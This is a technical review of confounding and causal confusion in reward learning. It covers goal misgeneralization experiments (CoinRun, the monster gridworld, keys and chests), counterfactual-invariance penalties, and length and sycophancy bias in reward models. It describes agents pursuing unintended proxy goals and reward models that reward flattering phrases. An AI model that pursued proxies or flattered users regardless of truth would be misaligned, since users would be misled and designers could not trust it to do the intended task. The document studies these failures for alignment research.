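Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with 30,000 comparisons for each of several conditions. Half the simulated users judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness, and the reward model was told which. When prompt type was unrelated to the user's objective, a plain model was 60.0% accurate on mismatched cases, such as a user judging helpfulness on a prompt written to elicit harm. When every training prompt matched its user's objective, accuracy fell to 54.9%. A more elaborate model, designed to discard features that revealed the user's objective, scored 58.9% against the plain model's 55.9% when 10%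 of the training prompts were mismatched, but only 53.5% when none were. Because the model was given each user's objective, the experiment mainly measures the effect of missing combinations of prompt type and objective. Hidden objectives would make the problem harder.

Later work tries to recover the relevant features automatically. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) separates them from sources of bias before training the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that the reward-relevant features can be identified, up to a reversible recoding, without being known in advance, if the data come from environments in which the irrelevant features vary enough.

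### When the person's perception is biased

People may also misjudge the results they are reacting to. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly picks among options while an AI system sees only the picks. Suppose the user overlooks half of all good results. Options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time then seem to succeed 40% and 30% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed at the lower rates, if both start with the same beliefs and decide in the same way. The system therefore cannot tell the two users apart, however long it observes their picks. In this example, the better option still looks better to the biased user.

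An experiment can expose *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The system makes an option the user trusts fail several times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures can make the chance of misclassifying them as small as desired. The same test would miss the user who overlooks good results, because that user sees failures correctly.

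### Which feedback helps with which ambiguity?

In the confounded delivery robot example, generous householders approved more deliveries and also owned more mats. If one householder compares two deliveries, generosity adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels out. Differences in what householders want do not cancel, so the deliveries to be compared should still be assigned at random.

| Feedback | Missing coverage: the mat is always at the door | Confounding: generous householders own more mats | Unseen inputs: the robot can't read notes |
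|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from the robot's own trials | Helps if the robot can move mats | Helps if the robot moves mats at random | No help |
| Active sampling of recorded rewards | Helps if some records show a stray mat | No help | No help |
| Comparisons of two deliveries | Helps if one is at a bare door | Helps if the same person judges both | No help |
| Comparisons with reasons | Helps if the robot can connect the words to what it sees | Helps if the reasons show what each person wants | Reveals that notes matter, but the robot must still read them |

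Selection is a separate problem when householders compare only the deliveries they choose to judge. The robot's owner then has to know which deliveries they skipped, or ask about those too.

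## Is goal misgeneralization a form of confounding?

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a learner that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. For example, a robot that learned to head for mats would earn full rewards until somebody moved a mat, and would then still head for the mat. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the first experimental demonstrations. Several researchers explain such failures as causal confusion. The best-known case, from the video game CoinRun, looks like a textbook example of confounding, but other cases fit that explanation badly.

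### CoinRun as a causal graph

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

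The causal graph for the training levels has four arrows:

- level generator → position of the end wall
- level generator → position of the coin
- position of the coin → reward
- the agent's path → reward

Reaching the wall correlates with reward because the generator puts the wall and the coin in the same place. The causal graph has no arrow from the wall to the reward. An intervention that moves the coin to the middle of the level removes the arrow from the generator to the coin, and reaching the wall then gives no reward.

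Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels broke the link enough that agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced this behavior further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the coin doesn't have to move far. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

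An agent can collect coins without pursuing them, because an agent running to the right will hit some by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their original agent scored almost the same as before.

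### The link to causal confusion

Langosco and colleagues suggest that training a model to make predictions that hold across varied environments might help it learn the true cause of its reward. In *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, Kirk and Krueger (2022) mainly ask whether larger models trained on fixed datasets will stay causally confused. They also explicitly link this confusion to goal misgeneralization, because a model that is confused about things related to its goal might competently bring about changes that earn no reward.

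*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a graph with two correlated features, only one of which affects the reward, and cites CoinRun as a case of goal misgeneralization. The paper notes that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason agents fail completely, but that it can also produce agents that succeed at the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) attributes the known examples of goal misgeneralization to spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment.

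On the strongest view, goal misgeneralization is a direct consequence of causal confusion and occurs when the proxy is easier to learn than the true cause. One version of this view attributes the confusion to how designers specify tasks. A reward is a heavily compressed message about what the designer wants, so several tasks can produce the same message. If "get the coin" and "reach the end" are equally likely at the outset, the uncertainty about the task, measured by its entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, is one bit. When the coin is always at the end, both tasks produce identical rewards, so the uncertainty is still one bit after any number of levels.

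On this account, a richer description of the task, such as an English sentence, should reduce the confusion. That seems right but incomplete, because the agent must first connect the word "coin" with something it sees. If every coin in training stood against a wall, the agent could connect the word with the wall.

Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing bit in another way. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a human identified the correct one with a single choice between two pictures. After more training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

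### Missing coverage is enough

Like the delivery robot's records, the original CoinRun training levels lack coverage. Among levels with the same layout, the coin is always at the wall. Adjusting for the common cause cannot help, because no level shows what reward the agent gets for reaching the wall when the coin is elsewhere.

The ambiguity would remain even without a common cause. Suppose the generator placed the wall first and then put the coin against it. The wall's position would determine where the coin is and where the agent earns its reward, so the association between wall and reward would be entirely causal, without confounding. But the training levels would look the same, so training would be no more likely to produce an agent that pursues the coin.

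Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the troublesome levels without mentioning causes. Let V(π; θ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ. A level fails to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal if

argmax_π V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_intended(π; θ),

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. The condition is deliberately one-sided. In a maze where cheese lies on the only route to a corner, a mouse that heads straight for the corner always gets the cheese. A mouse that wants only the cheese can stop before the corner, but that gives training no reason to penalise the corner-seeker.

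Defenders of the causal reading can accept all this. "Missing coverage" describes what the records lack. The causal graph also shows that somebody could move the coin without moving the wall, which the records alone could not establish. If missing coverage were the whole problem, even a few levels with the coin elsewhere should be enough to solve it, because they make comparisons between levels possible.

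### Monsters, shields and apples

Shah and colleagues found a case in which agents learned the wrong goal even though their training data was enough to distinguish it from the right one. Their monster gridworld is a 14-by-14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent earns 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, then on apples.

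Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, and went on collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

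The 25-step agents had plenty of evidence about the reward. They trained for at least 3 billion steps, earned a point for each apple and never earned one for picking up a shield. Anyone analysing their training records could work out that a shield gives no reward in itself. But monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so a policy that always prefers shields loses little reward in training. Suppose the monsters are gone in only 2% of training steps, but disappear after step 50 of a 200-step test. A policy that collects useless shields whenever the monsters are gone would waste 2% of its time in training and 75% in the test.

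Part of the reply is that the records included the rewards for shields but still covered few situations in which shields were no longer useful. Longer episodes added such situations without anyone intervening on the shields or the monsters.

Rare cases may also have little effect on training, even when they distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that did so in three maze tasks. In two of them, ordinary training produced proxy-seeking agents until the share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the corner became an imperfect guide, but the mouse kept using it until the region was quite large.

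Imitators that copied the brake lamp had the same weakness, since they neglected the few frames in which the lamp did not match conditions on the road. The monster gridworld can therefore count as causal confusion in the broad sense that the agent relies on something only correlated with the right action. It is not confounding, because an analyst could read the value of apples and shields directly from the rewards, with no common cause to adjust for.

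### Keys that really do open chests

Sometimes the proxy does help to earn the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

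If an agent collects k keys and can reach c chests, the most it can earn is

reward = min(k, c).

With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key adds one reward. With 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first five keys do. If an experimenter gave the agent an extra key in a random half of the training levels, they would correctly find that keys increase the reward. Randomisation, the standard remedy for confounding, would therefore support the proxy.

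Ngo and colleagues' explanation, a spurious correlation, doesn't fit this case. In their larger-scale example, an AI system might learn to value resources because many real-world tasks require them. The explanation doesn't quite fit that example either, because resources do help with those tasks. Even in CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, so moving right is a real, if unreliable, way to reach a coin. The program that only ran and jumped to the right still got more than half of the coins.

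The causal reading can be rescued by distinguishing means from ends. In the true graph, keys affect the reward only by opening chests:

key → opened chest → reward.

Among episodes with the same number of opened chests, those with more keys earn no more reward. An agent that treats keys as valuable in themselves behaves as if a second arrow ran directly from keys to reward. This is a mistake about causal structure, so "causal confusion" is a reasonable name for it if the term includes mistaking a means for an end. But the mistake comes from relying on a real effect outside the conditions in which it holds, not from a common cause. The feeding robot made a similar mistake when it applied a rule about the spoon's position to places behind the patient's head.

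Language models can show a similar pull towards keys. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded every time it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour, even though it was no longer useful. The experiment doesn't show whether rewards, written text or something else caused this attraction.

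### Is there any estimate to bias?

Confounding is a problem for estimates of causal effects, and an agent trained on the true reward may never make such an estimate. Langosco and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which changes a policy π in the direction that increases its expected total reward J. In simplified form,

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ],

where aₜ is the action taken in situation sₜ and Gₜ is the total reward from then on. Actions followed by high rewards become more likely. No term in the formula estimates what the end wall contributes to the reward. The agent chooses its own actions from what it observes, so averaging over enough episodes gives the correct gradient for the training levels.

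In the original CoinRun levels, a policy that always gets the coin and one that always reaches the wall both earn a reward of 10. The rewards therefore don't favor either policy, and there is no error for a causal adjustment to correct. What the agent learns depends on *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how arbitrary that outcome can be. It builds on a result from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to reach a yellow line. When the agent was offered a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, which suggests that it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in a simpler maze, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's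 starting weights and the training levels.

Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line, but others still chose the gem. A computer image represents yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either colour channel. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choice between the gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely a preference for one colour channel.

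Confounding should produce a more uniform error. With enough data of the same kind, a confounded estimate settles on the same wrong value each time, but these agents learned different goals under the same training procedure. In another set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal will result. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or provides more frequent feedback, as keys do. The online discussion *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* includes a similar guess that simple goals have the advantage, because more settings of a network's weights can produce them. One commenter there suspects that the order of learning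 matters more.

Earlier training can also affect the outcome. In Brown and Young's mazes, training on one feature could raise or lower the value agents placed on another. When agents trained on two goals in succession, they came to value the features common to both more and the second goal's other feature less. An agent may also have several goals. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, propose that subtle features of the environment determine which one it pursues.

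A defender of the confounding view could answer that many of these agents do contain an estimate. Langosco and colleagues' method trains an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently attributed the coin's reward to the wall or something near it.

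The actor, however, had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent continued through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The critic's mistake therefore does not fully explain the agent's goal. The critic's predictions were also accurate in the training levels and became wrong only when somebody moved the coin.

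The confounding view fits better when a system has to learn the reward itself. Tien and colleagues distinguish their work on human preferences from goal misgeneralization because, in goal misgeneralization, the true reward is assumed to be available throughout training. A reward model fitted to people's choices is an estimate, and confounding can bias it, as it did when doctors wrote most of a chatbot's specialist questions. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti found that their standard reward model learned the misleading feature in some training runs and the right one in others, so chance also affects what a reward model learns.

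### Which changes separate the goals?

Even where confounding is the wrong diagnosis, a causal graph helps in choosing tests. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the connection in general terms. Intervening on a hidden common cause creates new environments, and a policy that does well across them tends to be less sensitive to spurious correlations. Someone who wants to know what an agent has learned can list the candidate goals, consider each possible intervention, and keep those for which the candidates predict different behaviour. For CoinRun, the predictions are:

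| Change to the level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout, coin still at the wall | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin moved to the middle | Stops at the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin moved to the middle and wall made passable | Stops at the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall |

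A million new layouts would not rule out any of the three candidate goals. Moving the coin distinguishes the coin from the other two goals, and making the wall passable distinguishes those two from each other. Correcting the agent's goal by further training would also require rewards from enough of these levels to affect what it learns.

In the monster gridworld, the useful change is to remove the monsters, which makes shields worthless without affecting apples. For the keys, the designer needs the equation min(k, c) as well as the arrows, which show only that keys help to open chests. According to the equation, adding keys separates the goals only once keys outnumber the chests the agent can reach. A designer who increased the number of keys from 5 to 8 in levels with 10 chests would learn nothing about whether the agent valued keys for themselves.

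An agent may fail in a changed level simply because the level is harder. *ReCCoVER* (2022) addresses this by comparing the trained policy with one that ignores selected features. If the trained policy fails when a correlation is broken but the restricted policy does well, the ignored features probably caused the failure. The method is exploratory, and its developers still examined the changed environments by hand to find situations where an agent should rely on different features.

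A graph can help a designer choose only tests that involve the variables it includes. A designer studying the yellow line would probably have included its colour and shape, and tested agents with a yellow gem and a red line. Most agents would have chosen the gem, so the designer would have concluded that they were following colour. To discover that some had learned to look for green, the designer would have had to treat the image's colour channels as separate variables.

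## Why does the right debiasing penalty depend on the direction of causation?

A designer who knows in advance that a feature shouldn't matter can train the model with a penalty for outputs that vary with that feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to measure that variation. The resulting penalties usually conflict, and the right one depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

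They start from stress tests. Someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks whether a model still predicts the same sentiment. Let X be the text, Y the label to predict and Z the attribute that shouldn't matter. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f has *counterfactual invariance* when changing Z alone never changes its output:

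f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whatever the values z and z′.

A dataset normally contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out what it implies for quantities that ordinary data do contain.

### What invariance implies in each direction

Two tasks that use reviews have opposite causal directions. In the *helpfulness task*, a model reads a product review and predicts whether readers will vote it helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label, and the model predicts in the *causal direction*. The irrelevant attribute is sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't change the prediction. In the *rating task*, a model reads a film review and predicts the reviewer's star rating. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the model predicts in the *anti-causal direction*. Here the irrelevant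 attribute is genre.

In both tasks the text has three parts:

- W, which Z does not influence
- V, which Z influences but which has no causal link to Y
- B, which Z influences and which also has a causal link to Y

For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, and readers may find the detail helpful, so the detail belongs to B. Nobody has to sort the words into these parts, but the split matters because a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends on W alone. Ordinary training tends to produce a predictor that also uses V, because V carries information about Z, and Z may predict Y through a common cause. For instance, people who review books might be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers might be more willing to click "helpful".

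In the causal graph for the helpfulness task with a common cause U, the paths between W and Z are W → Y ← U → Z and W → Y ← B ← Z. Both have a collider at Y, which blocks association unless we condition on Y. W is therefore independent of Z, and any invariant predictor f satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z.

In the rating task, the arrow between W and Y is reversed, so the path is W ← Y ← U → Z, and W and Z are associated through Y. For example, if most well-rated films in the data are comedies, words of praise will be more common in reviews of comedies. Holding the rating fixed blocks the path, so an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning that its predictions are independent of genre among films with the same rating.

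Selection complicates the causal direction. Suppose a website keeps only reviews that are either cheerful or popular. This rule creates an association between sentiment and votes. Holding votes fixed removes that association but also opens the path through B. The conditional version therefore holds only if there is no confounding and the association is *purely spurious*, meaning that the rest of the text gives no further information about Y once W and Z are known.

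### Two penalties that conflict

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. It takes the largest difference between the averages that any function from a chosen family has under the two distributions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are the same. For a binary label and attribute, the penalties are

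marginal = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

conditional = Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y) ).

Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times one of these penalties, where λ sets its strength.

A small example shows the conflict. In the rating task, half the films have good ratings, and comedies make up 80% of the well-rated films and 20% of the others. The phrase "worth seeing" appears in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, whatever the genre. In the helpfulness task, half the reviews mention sizes, whatever their sentiment. A negative review that doesn't mention sizes has a 10% chance of a helpful vote. That chance is 40 percentage points higher for positive reviews, because of a common cause, and mentioning sizes adds another 40. A rating predictor that outputs 1 when a review contains "worth seeing" is perfectly invariant,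 and so is a helpfulness predictor that outputs 1 when a review mentions sizes.

| How often the invariant predictor answers 1 | Rating task (Z = 1 for comedies) | Helpfulness task (Z = 1 for positive reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, Z = 1 | 74% | 50% |
| All cases, Z = 0 | 26% | 50% |
| Cases with Y = 1, Z = 1 | 90% | 64% |
| Cases with Y = 1, Z = 0 | 90% | 83% |
| Cases with Y = 0, Z = 1 | 10% | 17% |
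| Cases with Y = 0, Z = 0 | 10% | 36% |

In the rating task, a predictor that ignores genre completely incurs no conditional penalty, but it does incur a marginal penalty for a 48-point gap. In the helpfulness task, only the conditional penalty is nonzero.

The wrong penalty can create the dependence it was meant to remove. A model in the rating task could close the 48-point gap by detecting the genre, then changing 32% of its favourable predictions for comedies to unfavourable and 32% of its unfavourable predictions for other films to favourable. This would reduce the marginal penalty to zero, but changing only a film's genre would then alter about a third of the predictions.

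Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because it compares groups of texts, while invariance concerns individual texts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each review begins with a capital letter, and a model outputs 1 if the review is capitalised or about a comedy, but not both. It outputs 1 half the time for every genre and rating, so both penalties are zero. But changing a review's genre to or from comedy always flips the prediction. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap between the penalties and invariance as a basic limit of observational data. The conditions can also mislead if the data lack some values of Z, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

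### Guarantees when the data change

An invariant predictor should cope better when the association between Y and Z changes. To make this precise, Veitch and colleagues call two distributions *causally compatible* if they have the same causal graph and the same proportions of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the common cause or in the selection rule. Their shift theorem concerns the invariant predictor with the lowest average loss in training, where loss is squared error or cross-entropy. This predictor also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in every causally compatible distribution, provided that one of the following holds:

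- the data are anti-causal
- the data are causal, with possible selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious
- the data are causal, with possible confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of W and the common cause add up, so that Y = g(W) + h(U) + noise.

In the anti-causal case, the proof uses Bayes' rule to show that the best prediction from W depends only on P(W | Y) and P(Y), neither of which changes. Additivity matters in the last case because a common cause could otherwise change how W relates to Y. If mentions of size help buyers of shoes but not buyers of books, how useful those mentions are overall depends on the share of products that are books.

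The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, so a predictor that isn't invariant may be better everywhere. Suppose the only informative word in a film review appears exactly when the film is both good and a comedy. An invariant predictor has to ignore the word, because the word depends on genre, and can only guess. But since the word always indicates a good film, another rule could predict "good" when it appears and "bad" otherwise. If half the films are good and half of the good ones are comedies, this rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does at least as well as guessing under every compatible distribution with equal numbers of good and bad films.

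Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if the conditions of the shift theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z that occurs appears with at least two different labels. In that case, any predictor that gains from Z under one distribution loses under another, where the association is reversed.

### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

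In a first experiment, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict whether clothing reviews had high star ratings. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", then selected the reviews so that the suffix was associated with the rating. Swapping the suffixes gave exact counterfactual versions of each review. Ratings cause the text, so the theory favours the conditional penalty. The swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could make predictions stable, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

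The next experiments used sentiment, with star ratings as a proxy. Models predicted either whether readers found a review helpful, a causal task, or whether the product had a "clothing" tag, an anti-causal task. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than no penalty did, as the film example's arithmetic suggests it might.

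The researchers also changed how often sentiment and label agreed, from 30% of reviews in training to as much as 80% in testing. Models without a penalty became steeply less accurate, falling below chance in the helpfulness task. Models with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy from this change, but they did somewhat worse on data like the training set because they no longer used the association. The text was real, but the researchers had created the associations, partly by setting different thresholds of "helpful" votes for positive and negative reviews.

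MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, has an unplanned association between words like "not" and the label "contradiction". Annotators received a sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence to fit, and they often used negation for contradictions. The label came first, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair.

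### The same conditions in fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, these conditions are definitions of fairness. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The marginal condition is *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions in each group. The conditional one is *equalized odds*, which requires those rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true outcome. Demographic parity and equalized odds are generally incompatible. Veitch and colleagues show that the causal structure determines which of the two a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies, but they leave open whether that is a sound ethical reason to choose between them.

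*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) offers demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness as alternative constraints for training reward models. In its test on employment data, imposing demographic parity reduced violations of that condition from 0.037 to 0.007 but left violations of equalized odds almost unchanged, at 0.111 compared with 0.112, with wide margins of error. The paper's version of counterfactual fairness requires equal average predictions across groups among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. This also compares groups, so it has the same gap as the other penalties.

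### What stays fixed when the world changes

The distinction between the two directions comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). The paper assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect carries no information about how common each cause is. If so, P(effect | cause) can stay the same when P(cause) changes, but P(cause | effect) generally cannot. Suppose a disease causes fever in 90% of patients, and 10% of healthy people also have a fever. When 1% of people have the disease, a person with a fever has it with probability 8%. When 10% do, the probability is 50%, although the fever rates among patients and healthy people haven't changed. This is why Veitch and colleagues' theorem requires the proportions of the labels to stay the same.

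Schölkopf and colleagues also predict when unlabelled examples should help a learner. In the causal direction, extra inputs tell the learner more about P(cause), but not about the mechanism. In the anti-causal direction, they may help. For example, extra images of handwritten digits can show where one digit's shapes end and another's begin. The researchers reanalysed earlier regression results and found that unlabelled data reduced errors in all seven datasets they had classed as anti-causal (p = 0.0156, the lowest value this test can give for seven datasets). In nine causal datasets, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523). They classified the datasets by their own judgement, but did so before the analysis. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing.

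Real data may contain several irrelevant attributes, each related to the label in a different way. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive the condition that the relevant features should satisfy for each relationship between an attribute A and the label Y:

| Relationship between A and Y | Valid condition on the features |
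|---|---|
| None | Independent of A, with or without holding Y fixed |
| Y causes A | Independent of A given Y |
| A common cause | Independent of A |
| Selection on both | Independent of A given Y |

They prove that no single condition is valid for all four relationships, so any method that always imposes the same one will fail on some dataset. If the relevant features themselves vary between data sources, the conditions change, and the comparison has to hold the source fixed too.

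Kaur and colleagues tested this with photographs of toys in which the type of toy influenced the lighting. Ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy under new lighting. Making the features independent of lighting raised accuracy to 72.7%. Requiring this independence only among examples with the same label raised it to 79.7%, and requiring it among examples with the same label and source, which is the correct condition, raised it to 85.4%. Even the wrong penalties helped at a suitable strength, but accuracy fell below 40% as the researchers made an incorrect one stronger. They tuned every method on examples that resembled the test data, and a designer facing an unknown change wouldn't have such examples.

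Data can sometimes reveal which relationship holds. Independence tests can distinguish the last three rows of the table if there are several sources of data, every attribute is recorded, and all the attributes associated with the label are related to it in the same way. But if the relevant features also vary between sources, the tests no longer work and someone has to specify the relationship.

### Which direction do human ratings follow?

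The wrong penalty can distort the objective a reward model learns. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply Veitch and colleagues' method to several unwanted influences, including answer length and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the truth. In their causal graph, the text determines the rating, and the unwanted attribute may also influence the rater directly, so they derive the marginal penalty. They also try a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

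The assumed direction is reasonable for ordinary ratings, because people read finished answers before choosing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the arrows the same way. But Wang and colleagues' sycophancy test reversed the direction. They took answers already marked as preferred or rejected and added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred ones and 20% of the rejected ones, so the label affected whether the phrase appeared. A perfect reward model that ignored the phrase would still give high rewards to 80% of the answers containing it and 20% of the others, so the marginal penalty would penalize the model.

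The results fit this reading. Wang and colleagues trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase "Yes, you are right" for 92.67% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. However, the user had suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so the phrase was true. The test measures whether a model drops a habitual phrase, but provides little evidence about whether it would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

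A test on film reviews fits the theory less neatly. The researchers filtered the data so that every positive review was linked to a particular topic, such as music. This filtering is a form of selection, for which the theory suggests comparing reviews with the same sentiment. The conditional penalty they used instead compared answers with the same preferred or rejected status. It reduced the bias most, but average accuracy was about 59%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% with the marginal penalty.

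*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also aims for rewards that are independent of irrelevant factors, without conditioning on the label. Its sycophancy test again adds a stock phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers. When the phrase no longer tracked preference, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while the new method's was 1.7 points lower. The stated theory doesn't obviously explain this result. The method removes information that predicts preference from the "irrelevant" part of its representation, but the phrase did predict preference in training, so this step does nothing to move the phrase into that part.

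Length is a harder case, even when people read the answers before rating them. The marginal penalty is right only if the other qualities of an answer are independent of its length, but a capable writer may produce answers that are both longer and better. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when the relevant and irrelevant parts of a text share a cause. In an extreme example, *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers at different intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of comparisons the longer answer was also the one meant to be better. A penalty that removed every association between reward and length in these data would also remove nearly all the association between reward and intended quality.

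In the same dataset, the direction of causation depends on the label as well as the text. Intended quality shaped the answers, so predicting it from them is anti-causal. Human judges, who preferred the intended winner 66.9% of the time, chose after reading the answers, so predicting their choices is causal. A team that replaced human choices with the intended quality levels to save money would also need to change its penalty.

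Annotators may also prefer an answer because it is longer, since extra words can carry useful detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length and notes that users sometimes ask for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two length corrections that reduced the correlation between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. If length does influence preference, the association between them is not purely spurious, and the invariant predictor may lose accuracy everywhere, like the film predictor that had to ignore its one useful word.

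The right length also depends on the task. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say summaries should be more concise than creative writing. If users who write different kinds of prompt also have different tastes, the effects of text and user are unlikely to be additive, which the shift theorem requires them to be.

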